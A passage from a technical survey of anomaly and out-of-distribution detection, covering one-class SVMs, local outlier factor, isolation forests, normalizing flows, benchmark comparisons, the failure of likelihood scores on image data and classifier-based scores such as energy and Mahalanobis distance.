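½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − ⟨w, ψ(xᵢ)⟩),

where w gives the direction of the plane, ρ its offset and ψ a transformation of the inputs. The bound on ν follows as before, with a lower ρ in place of a larger R².

A ball around the raw inputs fits well only when they form a round cloud, so both methods usually use a kernel, a measure of similarity such as k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The kernel defines ψ implicitly, and a ball in the transformed space can correspond to a curved region, or several separate regions, in the original input space. With this kernel, the two methods find the same boundary. The fitted model stores the support vectors, which are the reference points on or outside the boundary.

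According to the scikit-learn guide, the one-class support vector machine is sensitive to outliers in the reference data, its training time grows at least with the square of the sample size, and there is no exact formula for setting the kernel's width. The width matters because ν limits the share of points outside the boundary only for the reference data. With a large γ, which means a narrow kernel, the boundary fits the reference points tightly, and far more than a share ν of new normal inputs may fall outside it.

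Neural versions of SVDD also learn the transformation. Training can then fail because a network that maps every input to the centre c makes the penalty zero. Developers prevent this collapse by restricting the network or adding terms to the objective.

### Merging the model with the threshold

One-class methods combine the first and third steps, because the developer sets ν before fitting and the edge of the fitted region acts as the threshold. A developer using a density model can reduce false alarms from 5% to 1% just by moving the threshold t. SVDD should be refitted for the same change, because the best ball for 99% of the data may have a different centre as well as a larger radius.

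Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, merge the steps in another way. They train an ordinary classifier to separate normal data from synthetic anomalies, which they draw at random from a known distribution. Let h(x) be the density of the normal data relative to that of the synthetic points, and let s be the share of normal points in the training mix. The ideal classifier then accepts x exactly where

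h(x) > (1 − s)/s.

With equal numbers of normal and synthetic points, the boundary runs where the two densities are equal. With nine synthetic points for every normal one, it runs where the normal data are nine times as dense, so the mixing proportion sets the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the region their network accepts converges to the true one as the amount of data grows. In practice, though, Ruff and colleagues warn that evenly scattered synthetic points quickly become ineffective as the number of dimensions grows, because few land near the normal data.

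Having more features still makes estimation harder, even when the goal is only a single boundary. Zhou and colleagues cite an older method that estimates one contour directly, and its accuracy improves more slowly with sample size once there are more than two features.

A boundary alone also doesn't rank inputs, so researchers can't use it to compute an AUROC. If it flags 500 inputs and staff can inspect only 20, they have no basis for choosing which. Users can rank inputs by their distance from the boundary, but Ruff and colleagues caution that this may not reflect where normal data are common. For example, if a ball enclosed the idle and full-load readings of the machine above, the best scores would go to points in the empty region between them.

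### Local outlier factor

A single limit on distance fails when the normal data contain both dense and sparse clusters. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) illustrate this in *LOF* with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, one stray point far from both, and a second stray just outside the tight cluster. If the points in the loose cluster are further from their nearest neighbours than the second stray is from the tight cluster, any limit that flags this stray also flags the loose cluster.

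The local outlier factor (LOF) instead judges each point against its neighbours:

1. For each point o, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called k-distance(o).
2. Define the reachability distance from p to o as the larger of k-distance(o) and the actual distance d(p, o). This evens out random differences between points that are very close together.
3. The local density of p, written lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
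4. The score LOF(p) is the average of lrd(o)/lrd(p) over those neighbours o.

Suppose the average reachability distance is 0.1 in the tight cluster, 2 in the loose one, and 1 for the stray point beside the tight cluster. The local densities are 10, 0.5 and 1. The stray point scores 10/1 = 10, while typical members of either cluster score about 1. The stray point would have looked more normal than the whole loose cluster if scored by distance alone.

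LOF assumes that the density around a normal point is about the same as the density around its neighbours. Like a kernel density estimate, it stores all the reference points. It misses anomalies that form a group of more than k similar points in the reference data, because they are each other's neighbours and so score about 1, as normal points do. The scikit-learn guide reports that k = 20 works well in general but recommends more neighbours when over 10% of the points are outliers. No single cutoff works for every data set, because a score of 2 may be ordinary in one and highly unusual in another.

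### Isolation forests

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) relies on anomalies being few and different, which makes them easy to separate from the rest of the data.

1. Draw a small random sample of m reference points.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a random value between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample. Split the points at that value.
3. Split each part again in the same way, until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
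4. Repeat with new samples to build many trees.

A point's path length h(x) is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the place where the point ends up. If a tree stops early, the method adds an estimate of the splits that were still to come. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(m)), with c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m,

where E[h(x)] is the average path length over the trees and H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The quantity c(m) is the typical path length in a random tree of m points, so a point with a typical path scores 0.5 and one with a very short path scores close to 1. The machine-learning library Weka uses 100 trees of 256 points by default, for which c(m) is about 10.2. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example by Liu and colleagues in which it takes 12 random splits to isolate a normal point and only 4 to isolate an anomaly. As average path lengths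 in trees of 256 points, these would give scores of 0.44 and 0.76.

The method only checks which side of each split a point falls on, without estimating a density or measuring distances. If 255 readings lie between 0 and 1 and one reading is 10, a random split between 0 and 10 has a 90% chance of landing in the empty gap and isolating the odd reading at once. Wide gaps tend to occur where the density is low, so path lengths often rank points much as a density would, but the method doesn't need the large samples that density estimation does.

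The trees store only features and split values. Building them from small samples takes little computation and thins out any clusters of anomalies in the reference data, which would otherwise be hard to separate. Choosing features at random works poorly when most features are irrelevant. If only one feature in 1,000 reveals the anomaly and trees are at most eight splits deep, fewer than one tree in 100 will, on average, use that feature on the anomaly's path. The score also doesn't reflect how far a new input lies outside the range of the reference data. If all the reference readings were between 0 and 1, readings of 2 and 2,000 would follow the same paths and get the same score.

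### Autoencoders and normalizing flows

Photographs have many thousands of pixels, but the ways in which normal photographs vary are far fewer. Autoencoders build on this assumption. An encoder network f compresses each input to a short code, a decoder network g rebuilds the input from the code, and training adjusts both to minimise the average reconstruction error,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖².

The model stores only the weights of the two networks. If both are linear, it finds the same directions as PCA, while deeper networks can follow curved surfaces. The code must be long enough for the network to rebuild the full variety of normal inputs, but short enough that it can't simply copy every input, including anomalies.

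Normalizing flows assume that a smooth, reversible transformation can turn the normal data into a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. A network f maps each input x to a point z = f(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x exactly:

p_x(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |det J_f(x)|.

Here J_f(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, if f(x) = x/2 in one dimension, the density at x = 2 is the standard Gaussian density at 1, about 0.242, times ½, or 0.121. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the density of the reference data. Designers normally use layers whose matrix of derivatives is triangular, so that the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries and quick to compute.

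Because the transformation must be reversible, z has as many dimensions as x, and a flow can't compress the data as an autoencoder does. The choice of layers also restricts the shapes a flow can learn. When Ruff and colleagues fitted a flow to the two separate crescents, they got a single connected region. Flows can therefore have a noticeable approximation error even though they are flexible.

### Broad comparisons

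No family of models is best for all kinds of data. Ruff and colleagues tested nine detectors on photographs of 15 kinds of material and manufactured goods. For screws, SVDD had an AUROC of 8.6%, far below chance, while a neural one-class model reached 86.9%. For zippers, PCA reached 82.8% but an autoencoder reached 35.0%.

Larger comparisons mostly use tabular data. For years the standard benchmark was ADBench (2022). *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes it as covering 30 algorithms and 57 data sets, 47 of them originally tabular. In its tests, no unsupervised detector was reliably better than the others.

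Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, compared 18 detectors on the 47 tabular data sets. They ran each test with clean reference data and again with the anomalies left in at their natural rate. They also corrected an error in the original benchmark code, which duplicated the rows of small data sets before splitting them, so that most test rows had a copy in the training set.

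Two of the detectors, ZEN and FOCUS, are the paper's own. Both build on TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables to predict missing labels in new tables. ZEN uses TabPFN's internal features to score each input by its average distance to its nearest reference points. It gives less weight to isolated reference points, since these may be undetected anomalies. FOCUS also fine-tunes TabPFN on the reference data.

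Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, assembled a much larger benchmark of 2,446 data sets. In 790, the anomalies are real events such as fraud or equipment failure. In 856, they are members of other classes, and the other 800 data sets are synthetic. The researchers trained 14 detectors on normal data only. For methods with adjustable settings, they averaged the results over many settings instead of reporting the best. They ranked the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve.

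The table shows selected results from both studies, with AUROCs in percent. A lower rank is better.

| Detector | AUROC, anomalies in reference data | AUROC, clean reference data | Mean rank among 14 on 2,446 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS (fine-tuned TabPFN) | 80.0 | 85.9 | – |
| ZEN (TabPFN features) | 79.7 | 85.2 | – |
| Isolation forest | 76.4 | 79.6 | 9.56 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73.9 | 85.1 | 6.68 |
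| PCA | 72.5 | 76.7 | – |
| Deep SVDD | 70.9 | 74.7 | – |
| One-class support vector machine | 70.1 | 75.6 | 8.15 |
| Local outlier factor | 65.4 | 82.9 | 6.20 |
| OutFormer (pretrained detector) | – | – | 4.84 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | – | – | 4.88 |
| TabPFN prediction errors | – | – | 5.22 |

Isolation forest was the best of the older methods when the reference data contained anomalies, but ranked twelfth of 14 on Ding and colleagues' clean data. Contamination probably explains much of the difference, since it lowers LOF's score by over 17 points but isolation forest's by only about 3. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) also tested 17 detectors on the 47 ADBench tables, and its results were close to those for contaminated data, with isolation forest second at 76.2% and LOF at 65.8%.

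Ding and colleagues argue that the anomalies in ADBench mostly resemble Gaussian noise added to all features at once, which suits plain nearest-neighbour distance. Nearly half of ADBench's data sets have fewer than 20 features, and some are near-duplicates. Bershtman and Cohen's results depend on these data sets, so their ranking may not carry over to subtler anomalies.

Detectors built on pretrained models came first in both studies, though the lead was sometimes small. On clean data, FOCUS beat plain nearest-neighbour distance by 0.8 points in mean AUROC but had a slightly worse mean rank. OutFormer, which members of Ding's group developed, significantly outperformed every other detector in their tests, but its mean rank was almost the same as the mixture ensemble's. The mixtures were much slower to run. Neural networks trained from scratch on each data set often did worse than simple classical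 methods.

### Choosing a model without labelled anomalies

A developer with no labelled anomalies can't choose a model by how well it detects them, but can compare density models by the likelihood they assign to held-out normal data, provided the models use the same representation. This comparison measures only how well each model fits normal inputs, and it doesn't work for LOF or isolation forests, because their scores are not densities.

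Even careful examples use labels for this choice. When Ruff and colleagues demonstrated a one-class support vector machine on thyroid patients, they chose the kernel width by AUROC on a validation set with nine labelled anomalies. The best AUROC was only 83.9%, and from this they realized they had forgotten to put the features on a common scale. The mistake would have been harder to notice without labels.

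The averages in *MacrOData* are therefore more useful to such a developer than results with the best settings, because they indicate how well a detector performs with blindly chosen settings. Changing the settings affected the performance of neural networks trained on each data set most, and that of ensembles such as isolation forests and groups of mixture models much less. The pretrained detectors had no settings to tune. Some researchers use past data sets with known anomalies to predict which model will suit a new data set, but this works only if the new data resemble the old.

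Knowing whether the reference data are clean narrows the choice further. Nearest-neighbour distance is a strong and simple starting point for data that somebody has checked, but isolation forest is safer for unchecked records. Bershtman and Cohen recommend FOCUS for users who don't know which case applies, since it had the highest mean AUROC in both. However, they used a different fixed configuration for each case, so these users would still have to choose between the two.

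*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns against relying on averages over very different data sets and favours comparisons under well-defined conditions. Some network-security benchmarks, for instance, report results separately for each type of attack. A developer who expects a certain type of anomaly can learn more from these results than from an overall ranking.

The choice of method may depend on the computing power available. ZEN and FOCUS need a graphics processor and handle about 3,500 inputs a minute on a single A100, and Bershtman and Cohen have not tested them with more than 10,000 reference rows. Ding and colleagues recommend LOF for machines without a graphics processor.

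## Scoring by likelihood and reconstruction error

After fitting a model, the developer needs a rule that uses it to give each input a score. The most direct scores are the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), for a density model and the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², for a model that rebuilds each input x as x̂. Both are high for the contradictory sensor readings at (2, −2). On photographs, however, both can be lower for foreign inputs than for normal ones, and researchers disagree about why.

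### The likelihood failure

Nalisnick and colleagues reported the problem in 2018, and Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang found it independently. Nalisnick's group trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one image dataset, then computed the likelihood of new images from that dataset and from a different one. The table gives averages in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

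| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of about 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for the house numbers. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and neither averaging five flows nor stopping the training early helped. The failure does not occur in the other direction, since a flow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

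Newer flows have the same problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN, which means the flow scored the house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 image in about nine out of ten pairs.

### Low variance and typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues' first explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less. Under a standard Gaussian model in d dimensions, data with mean 0 and variance v in each coordinate have an average negative log-likelihood of (d/2)(log 2π + v), so data that vary less have a higher average log-likelihood and look more normal. The group derived a similar approximation for one restricted type of flow and found that it predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the flow's parameters.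 When they moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose.

If an all-grey picture can have a higher likelihood than any photograph, high density may be the wrong sign of normality. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the negative log-density is 919 + ½‖x‖², which is lowest at the origin. In d dimensions, the squared length of a sample has mean d and variance 2d, as in Reiss and colleagues' model of irrelevant attributes, so here it averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore have a negative log-density of around 1,419, with a standard deviation of about 22, compared with 919 at the origin. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical sample, yet the chance of drawing a point with a squared length below 500 is less than one in 10⁴¹ because there is so little volume near the origin.

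Nearly all samples instead fall in a thin shell where −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. This shell is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs outside it. For a single input the score is

s(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

with H estimated by the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. In the Gaussian example the origin scores 500, and most samples score below 45. In support of the idea, they note that flows trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything like a house number, despite the high density there.

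The test assumes that foreign inputs have unusually high or low likelihoods, so it cannot detect those whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. Li and colleagues add that the choice of which quantity to test is arbitrary. The average of the 1,000 coordinates also concentrates around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the origin is typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 passes the typicality test because its squared length is exactly 1,000, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations from 0.

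### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles, and every side length u between 0 and 1 metre is equally likely. If an engineer records the side, every tile has density 1. If the engineer records the area v = u², the density is 1/(2√v), which is 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9, so the small tile looks nine times as normal as the large one. Recording w = 1 − (1 − u)² reverses the order, even though all three measurements contain the same information.

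Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an object should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the detector receives. They then construct a description that produces any ranking at all:

1. Choose any continuous score r(x) that stays above some positive number, such as one that is highest for anomalies.
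2. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last one by the integral of p/r along it, from 0 to its current value.
3. The new coordinate stretches space by a factor of p(x)/r(x), so the density becomes p(x) divided by p(x)/r(x), which is r(x).

A perfect density model in the new coordinates therefore ranks inputs exactly as r does. One choice of r makes the density the same everywhere, so the typicality test fails too. Le Lan and Dinh also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of one normal and one anomalous input without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the features follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to detect anomalies either.

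Le Lan and Dinh concede that developers rarely distort their inputs to mislead a detector. But cameras, image processing and resizing all transform the data, and nobody chose these transformations to make low density coincide with abnormality. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels of an image are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times as large. The two groups therefore have equal density, and a density score flags only the grey pixels.

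The argument does not apply to anomalies where the true density is zero. The density there remains zero under any smooth, reversible relabelling, so a perfect model would always catch them.

### Estimation error and model bias

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that when models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to house numbers, the fitted models are in error. In their view, the true CIFAR-10 distribution has zero density at images of house numbers, because nobody would expect to draw one from it, even with infinitely many samples.

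A tiny estimation error can be enough to make a model give house numbers a higher density than normal images. Suppose the model's density is (1 − ε)p + εq, where p is the true density, q is a density for house numbers, and ε is one in a billion. The negative log-likelihood of a normal image rises by about a billionth, which no held-out sample would reveal. But if q at a house number is 10⁹⁹⁴ times p at a typical photograph, the model gives the house number a density 10⁹⁸⁵ times higher than the photograph's. Only one in a billion images generated by this model would be a house number, so the absence of house numbers among a flow's samples is as consistent with estimation error as with typicality.

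Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere, so they doubt that the two distributions are really disjoint. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that the failures of plain likelihood do not prove that a model is badly calibrated, because a generalised typicality test worked well in its experiments. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can measure the true density of a house-number image under the CIFAR-10 distribution.

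The type of model matters whichever side is right. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes an error like that of the single Gaussian fitted to readings from an idling and a fully loaded machine, where the peak falls at values that almost never occur. It adds that comparing models by held-out likelihood, as is usual, does not test for this error. Li and colleagues attribute poor detection by flows trained on raw pixels to a built-in tendency to model correlations between nearby pixels rather than what the picture shows. Researchers have improved detection by redesigning the layers to weaken this tendency.

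Such a preference would favour simple images. Joan Serrà and colleagues found that an image's likelihood closely tracks how far the PNG format can compress it. Bomatter and colleagues likewise found that the images with the highest likelihoods were simple ones with constant backgrounds.

But a more accurate density model does not always detect foreign inputs better. Li and colleagues give an example where normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, for an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model centred far below 0 ranks them by their value alone and reaches 0.921, because foreign inputs tend to be larger. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually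 fell as the models improved. Zhang and colleagues prove that a wrong model can beat the true density in this way only if the normal and foreign distributions overlap.

### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

A developer can compare the density with a second one that stands for foreign inputs. The score is then

s(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p(x),

where p_bg is the background density. Relabelling the inputs multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the problem with the tiles disappears. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop had already interpreted plain density scoring as a ratio with a uniform background. This exposes the hidden assumption, since a background that is uniform in side length is not uniform in area.

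If p_bg is the true distribution of the foreign inputs, no score detects them better than the likelihood ratio at any given false alarm rate, but the developer has to guess that distribution. Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) train the background model on normal images, randomly corrupted to destroy the content while keeping the background statistics. They assume that foreign images differ from normal ones in content but share these statistics. Others train the background model on a large general collection of images, but such a collection may be hard to find outside photography.

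Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction uses a compressor instead of a second model. It scores an image by subtracting the size of its PNG file from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. A simple image has low values for both, so its simplicity no longer makes it look normal. The correction assumes that the compressor is a sensible background model for the data, and many kinds of sensor data have no suitable compressor.

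Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for practically any score, there are other distributions on which it does no better than chance. For example, rotating every sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian about the origin onto the right half of the horizontal axis produces a clearly different distribution. But the Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change, so a likelihood detector that flags 5% of the original points also flags only 5% of the rotated ones.

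### Gradients from partly trained models

Another group of scores measures how strongly an input would change the model if training continued on it. The assumption is that familiar inputs would hardly change a trained model's parameters, while foreign ones would change them a lot. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, apply this to Glow:

1. For each layer, compute the gradient of the input's log-likelihood with respect to the layer's parameters, and take the logarithm of its squared length.
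2. Fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on normal images that were not used for training.
3. Score a new input by its negative log-likelihood under these Gaussians, added up over the layers.

Relabelling the inputs adds a term to the log-likelihood, but the term doesn't depend on the parameters and so drops out of the gradient.

Montazeran and Köthe's main finding is that the flow often needs only part of its training. A flow trained on SVHN for 10 passes through the data had an AUROC of 0.977 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.924 after the full 250 passes. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.865 against SVHN after 100 passes, compared with 0.819 after full training.

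Stopping training early can also worsen detection. The same CIFAR-10 flow reached 0.589 against small ImageNet photographs after 100 passes, but 0.700 after full training. A flow trained on the ImageNet photographs reached 0.895 against SVHN after 40 passes and 0.999 at the end. In these single-image tests on colour pictures, the stopping points range from 10 to 150 passes, depending on the training data. A developer without out-of-distribution examples has no clear way to choose one.

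### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues score an image without using its likelihood. They use a continuous normalizing flow, which turns Gaussian noise into an image in many small steps and can run backwards to turn an image into noise. For a small colour image, this noise consists of 3,072 numbers. If the image is normal and the flow is accurate, the numbers should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the detector checks this with two statistics.

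The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, compares the distribution of the numbers with the Gaussian curve. It would flag the point whose coordinates all equal 1. The second detects patterns among the numbers by dividing the standard deviation of their power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency, by the spectrum's mean. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if the numbers form stripes or checkerboards. The detector converts each statistic to its rank among normal images and uses the higher rank as the score.

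This goodness-of-fit test assumes that the flow turns foreign images into noise that fails at least one of the checks. Le Lan and Dinh's swapping argument implies that even a perfect flow can't guarantee this. Many reversible maps turn the normal data into the same Gaussian, and some of them turn a given foreign image into noise that passes every check. Whether the test detects that image therefore depends on which map the network learns.

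It did well in practice. The table shows AUROCs from Bomatter and colleagues' tests. The ensemble score averages the log-likelihoods of five models and subtracts their variance, on the assumption that the variance is higher for foreign images. Density of states estimation (DoSE) checks whether the likelihood and its two components all have values common among normal images.

| Normal data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Ensemble | DoSE | Noise test |
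|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

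Most of the repairs improve detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but they often worsen it on other pairs. The complexity correction does worse than plain likelihood on four of the six pairs. Typicality fails on CIFAR-10 against CelebA because the likelihoods of the CelebA portraits overlap with those of the normal images and are more tightly bunched, which makes the portraits look more typical than the normal images. The ensemble's assumption did not hold for these flows, because their five versions disagreed about as much on normal images as on foreign ones.

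The noise test gives false alarms on normal images with large patches of constant background, because the flow fails to turn these patches into proper noise. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. On images with altered contrast, however, it reached only 0.60, while typicality reached 0.69.

### When reconstruction error fails

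Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the negative log-likelihood of x under a Gaussian centred on x̂ with the same variance in every direction. It also depends on the choice of units. If a sensor records in millimetres instead of metres, the same discrepancy contributes a million times as much to the score.

The reconstruction error measures how far an input lies from the set of inputs that the model can rebuild, and this set may extend well beyond the normal data. In the two-sensor example, the point (10, 10) has an error of 0 because it lies on the diagonal that PCA keeps. Its squared Mahalanobis distance, however, is about 105, far above the 1% threshold of 9.21. Autoencoders can likewise give low errors to abnormal points, but along curved surfaces. In Ruff and colleagues' test on zippers, the autoencoder did worse than chance because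 it usually rebuilt a defective zipper better than an intact one.

Averaging over an image can also hide a small anomaly. Suppose a scan has 50,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the model rebuilds each with an error of 0.05, giving a mean squared error of 0.0025. A 50-pixel lesion rebuilt with an error of 0.5 per pixel adds only about 0.00025, which ordinary variation between patients could easily exceed. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports better results on abdominal CT scans with the Wasserstein distance than with mean squared error. The Wasserstein distance measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. Reconstructions also show where an image is unusual. In the same paper, they located the anomalies that had caused a liver-mapping model to fail.

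Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, give the developer more control over the reconstruction. The detector adds a chosen amount of noise to the input, has the model remove it, and scores the difference between the result and the original. If the detector adds too little noise, most of the input stays visible and the model can restore almost anything, but if it adds too much, even normal images come back changed.

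Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which also approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on the texture collection.

Alvin Heng and colleagues (2024) score an image by the path between it and noise rather than by its reconstruction, measuring how quickly the path changes and how sharply it bends. Bomatter and colleagues report that the results on CIFAR-10 against CelebA depended on how Heng's team brought the images to the same size. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the smaller images but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had blurred one of the two collections, and the detector had been picking up the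 blur.

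## Scoring by distance and by classifier confidence

A developer with a trained classifier can compute a score from it without fitting a separate model of the inputs. The network turns an input x into a feature vector z, usually the values in the layer just before the output, and then computes a logit f_k for each class k. Some scores use the logits to measure the classifier's confidence, and others measure how far z lies from the features of the reference data. Neither kind requires changing the network, so developers can add either to a classifier already in use.

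### Scores from the logits

Let p_k = e^(f_k) / Σⱼ e^(f_j) be the softmax share of class k. The three most common scores are:

- maximum softmax probability: s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k
- maximum logit: s(x) = −max_k f_k
- energy: s(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k)

Suppose that the food classifier produces the logits (10, 6, 5) for a pizza and, as before, (6, 2, 1) for the selfie.

| | Pizza: (10, 6, 5) | Selfie: (6, 2, 1) |
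|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Softmax score | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Maximum-logit score | −10 | −6 |
| Energy score | −10.02 | −6.02 |

Each logit for the pizza is 4 higher than the selfie's logit for the same class. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by e⁴, which cancels, so both pictures get the same softmax score and no threshold on it can separate them. An energy threshold of −8 accepts the pizza and flags the selfie. Energy and maximum logit usually behave alike because, apart from the sign, they differ by at most log K with K classes, or 1.10 with three.

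However, the training loss depends only on the softmax shares, which do not change when the same number is added to all of an image's logits. Training therefore does not directly require normal images to have high logits. One possible reason they often do, according to the familiarity hypothesis, is that foreign images activate fewer of the features that raise logits.

Foreign images can still activate many features if their backgrounds resemble those in the training images. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that branches and flowers often appear both in photographs of birds and butterflies and in foreign pictures of natural scenes. They find the patches of each training image that the network associates only weakly with the correct class, treat these as background, and fine-tune the network to respond to them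 less strongly. The fine-tuning also weakened the network's response to real foreign images.

Other methods adjust the input, features or logits before computing a score. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and slightly alters the input to raise the classifier's confidence. Dividing by a temperature would not help with the selfie, since the differences between its logits would still match the pizza's. ReAct caps unusually high feature values, while ASH and SCALE reshape or rescale the features.

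### Scores from distances between features

The Mahalanobis score models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. It gives each class its own mean μ_k but uses one covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

s(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

A small example shows how this differs from confidence. Suppose z has two features, and two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier then uses only the first feature, with logits z₁ and −z₁.

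| Input | Larger softmax share | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, between the classes: (0, 0) | 50% | 1 |
| Foreign, far from both: (4, 5) | 99.97% | 34 |
| Foreign, at a class mean: (1, 0) | 88% | 0 |

The softmax score ranks the ordinary input at (0, 0) as the most suspicious of the three and the distant one as the least. The Mahalanobis score puts those two in the right order. Neither score can detect the foreign input at (1, 0), because its features are exactly those of a typical normal input.

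A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. This reduces the influence of directions in which features vary regardless of class.

The nearest-neighbour score assumes no shape for the clouds. The detector stores the features of the reference data, usually scaled to length 1, and computes

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector. With k above 1, a single stray reference point near a foreign input can't make that input look normal. The cost is that the detector has to keep and search the stored features, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the means and one matrix.

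Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, combine distance with classifier confidence. They split the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. For a new image, they count the features that fall outside each cluster's ranges and keep the lowest count for each class. The final score is the average of these counts over the classes, weighted by softmax share. If an image gets a 70% share for trucks with a count of 10, and a 30% share for cars with a count of 40, it scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19.

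### Hybrids of features and logits

Since confidence and distance can fail on different inputs, some scores combine them. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) first uses PCA to find the main directions of the reference features. It measures the length r of the part of z outside those directions and treats a multiple of it, αr, as the logit of an extra "foreign" class. The constant α brings αr to about the same size as the largest logits on normal data. The score is the softmax share of the extra class:

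s(x) = e^(αr) / (e^(αr) + Σ_k e^(f_k)).

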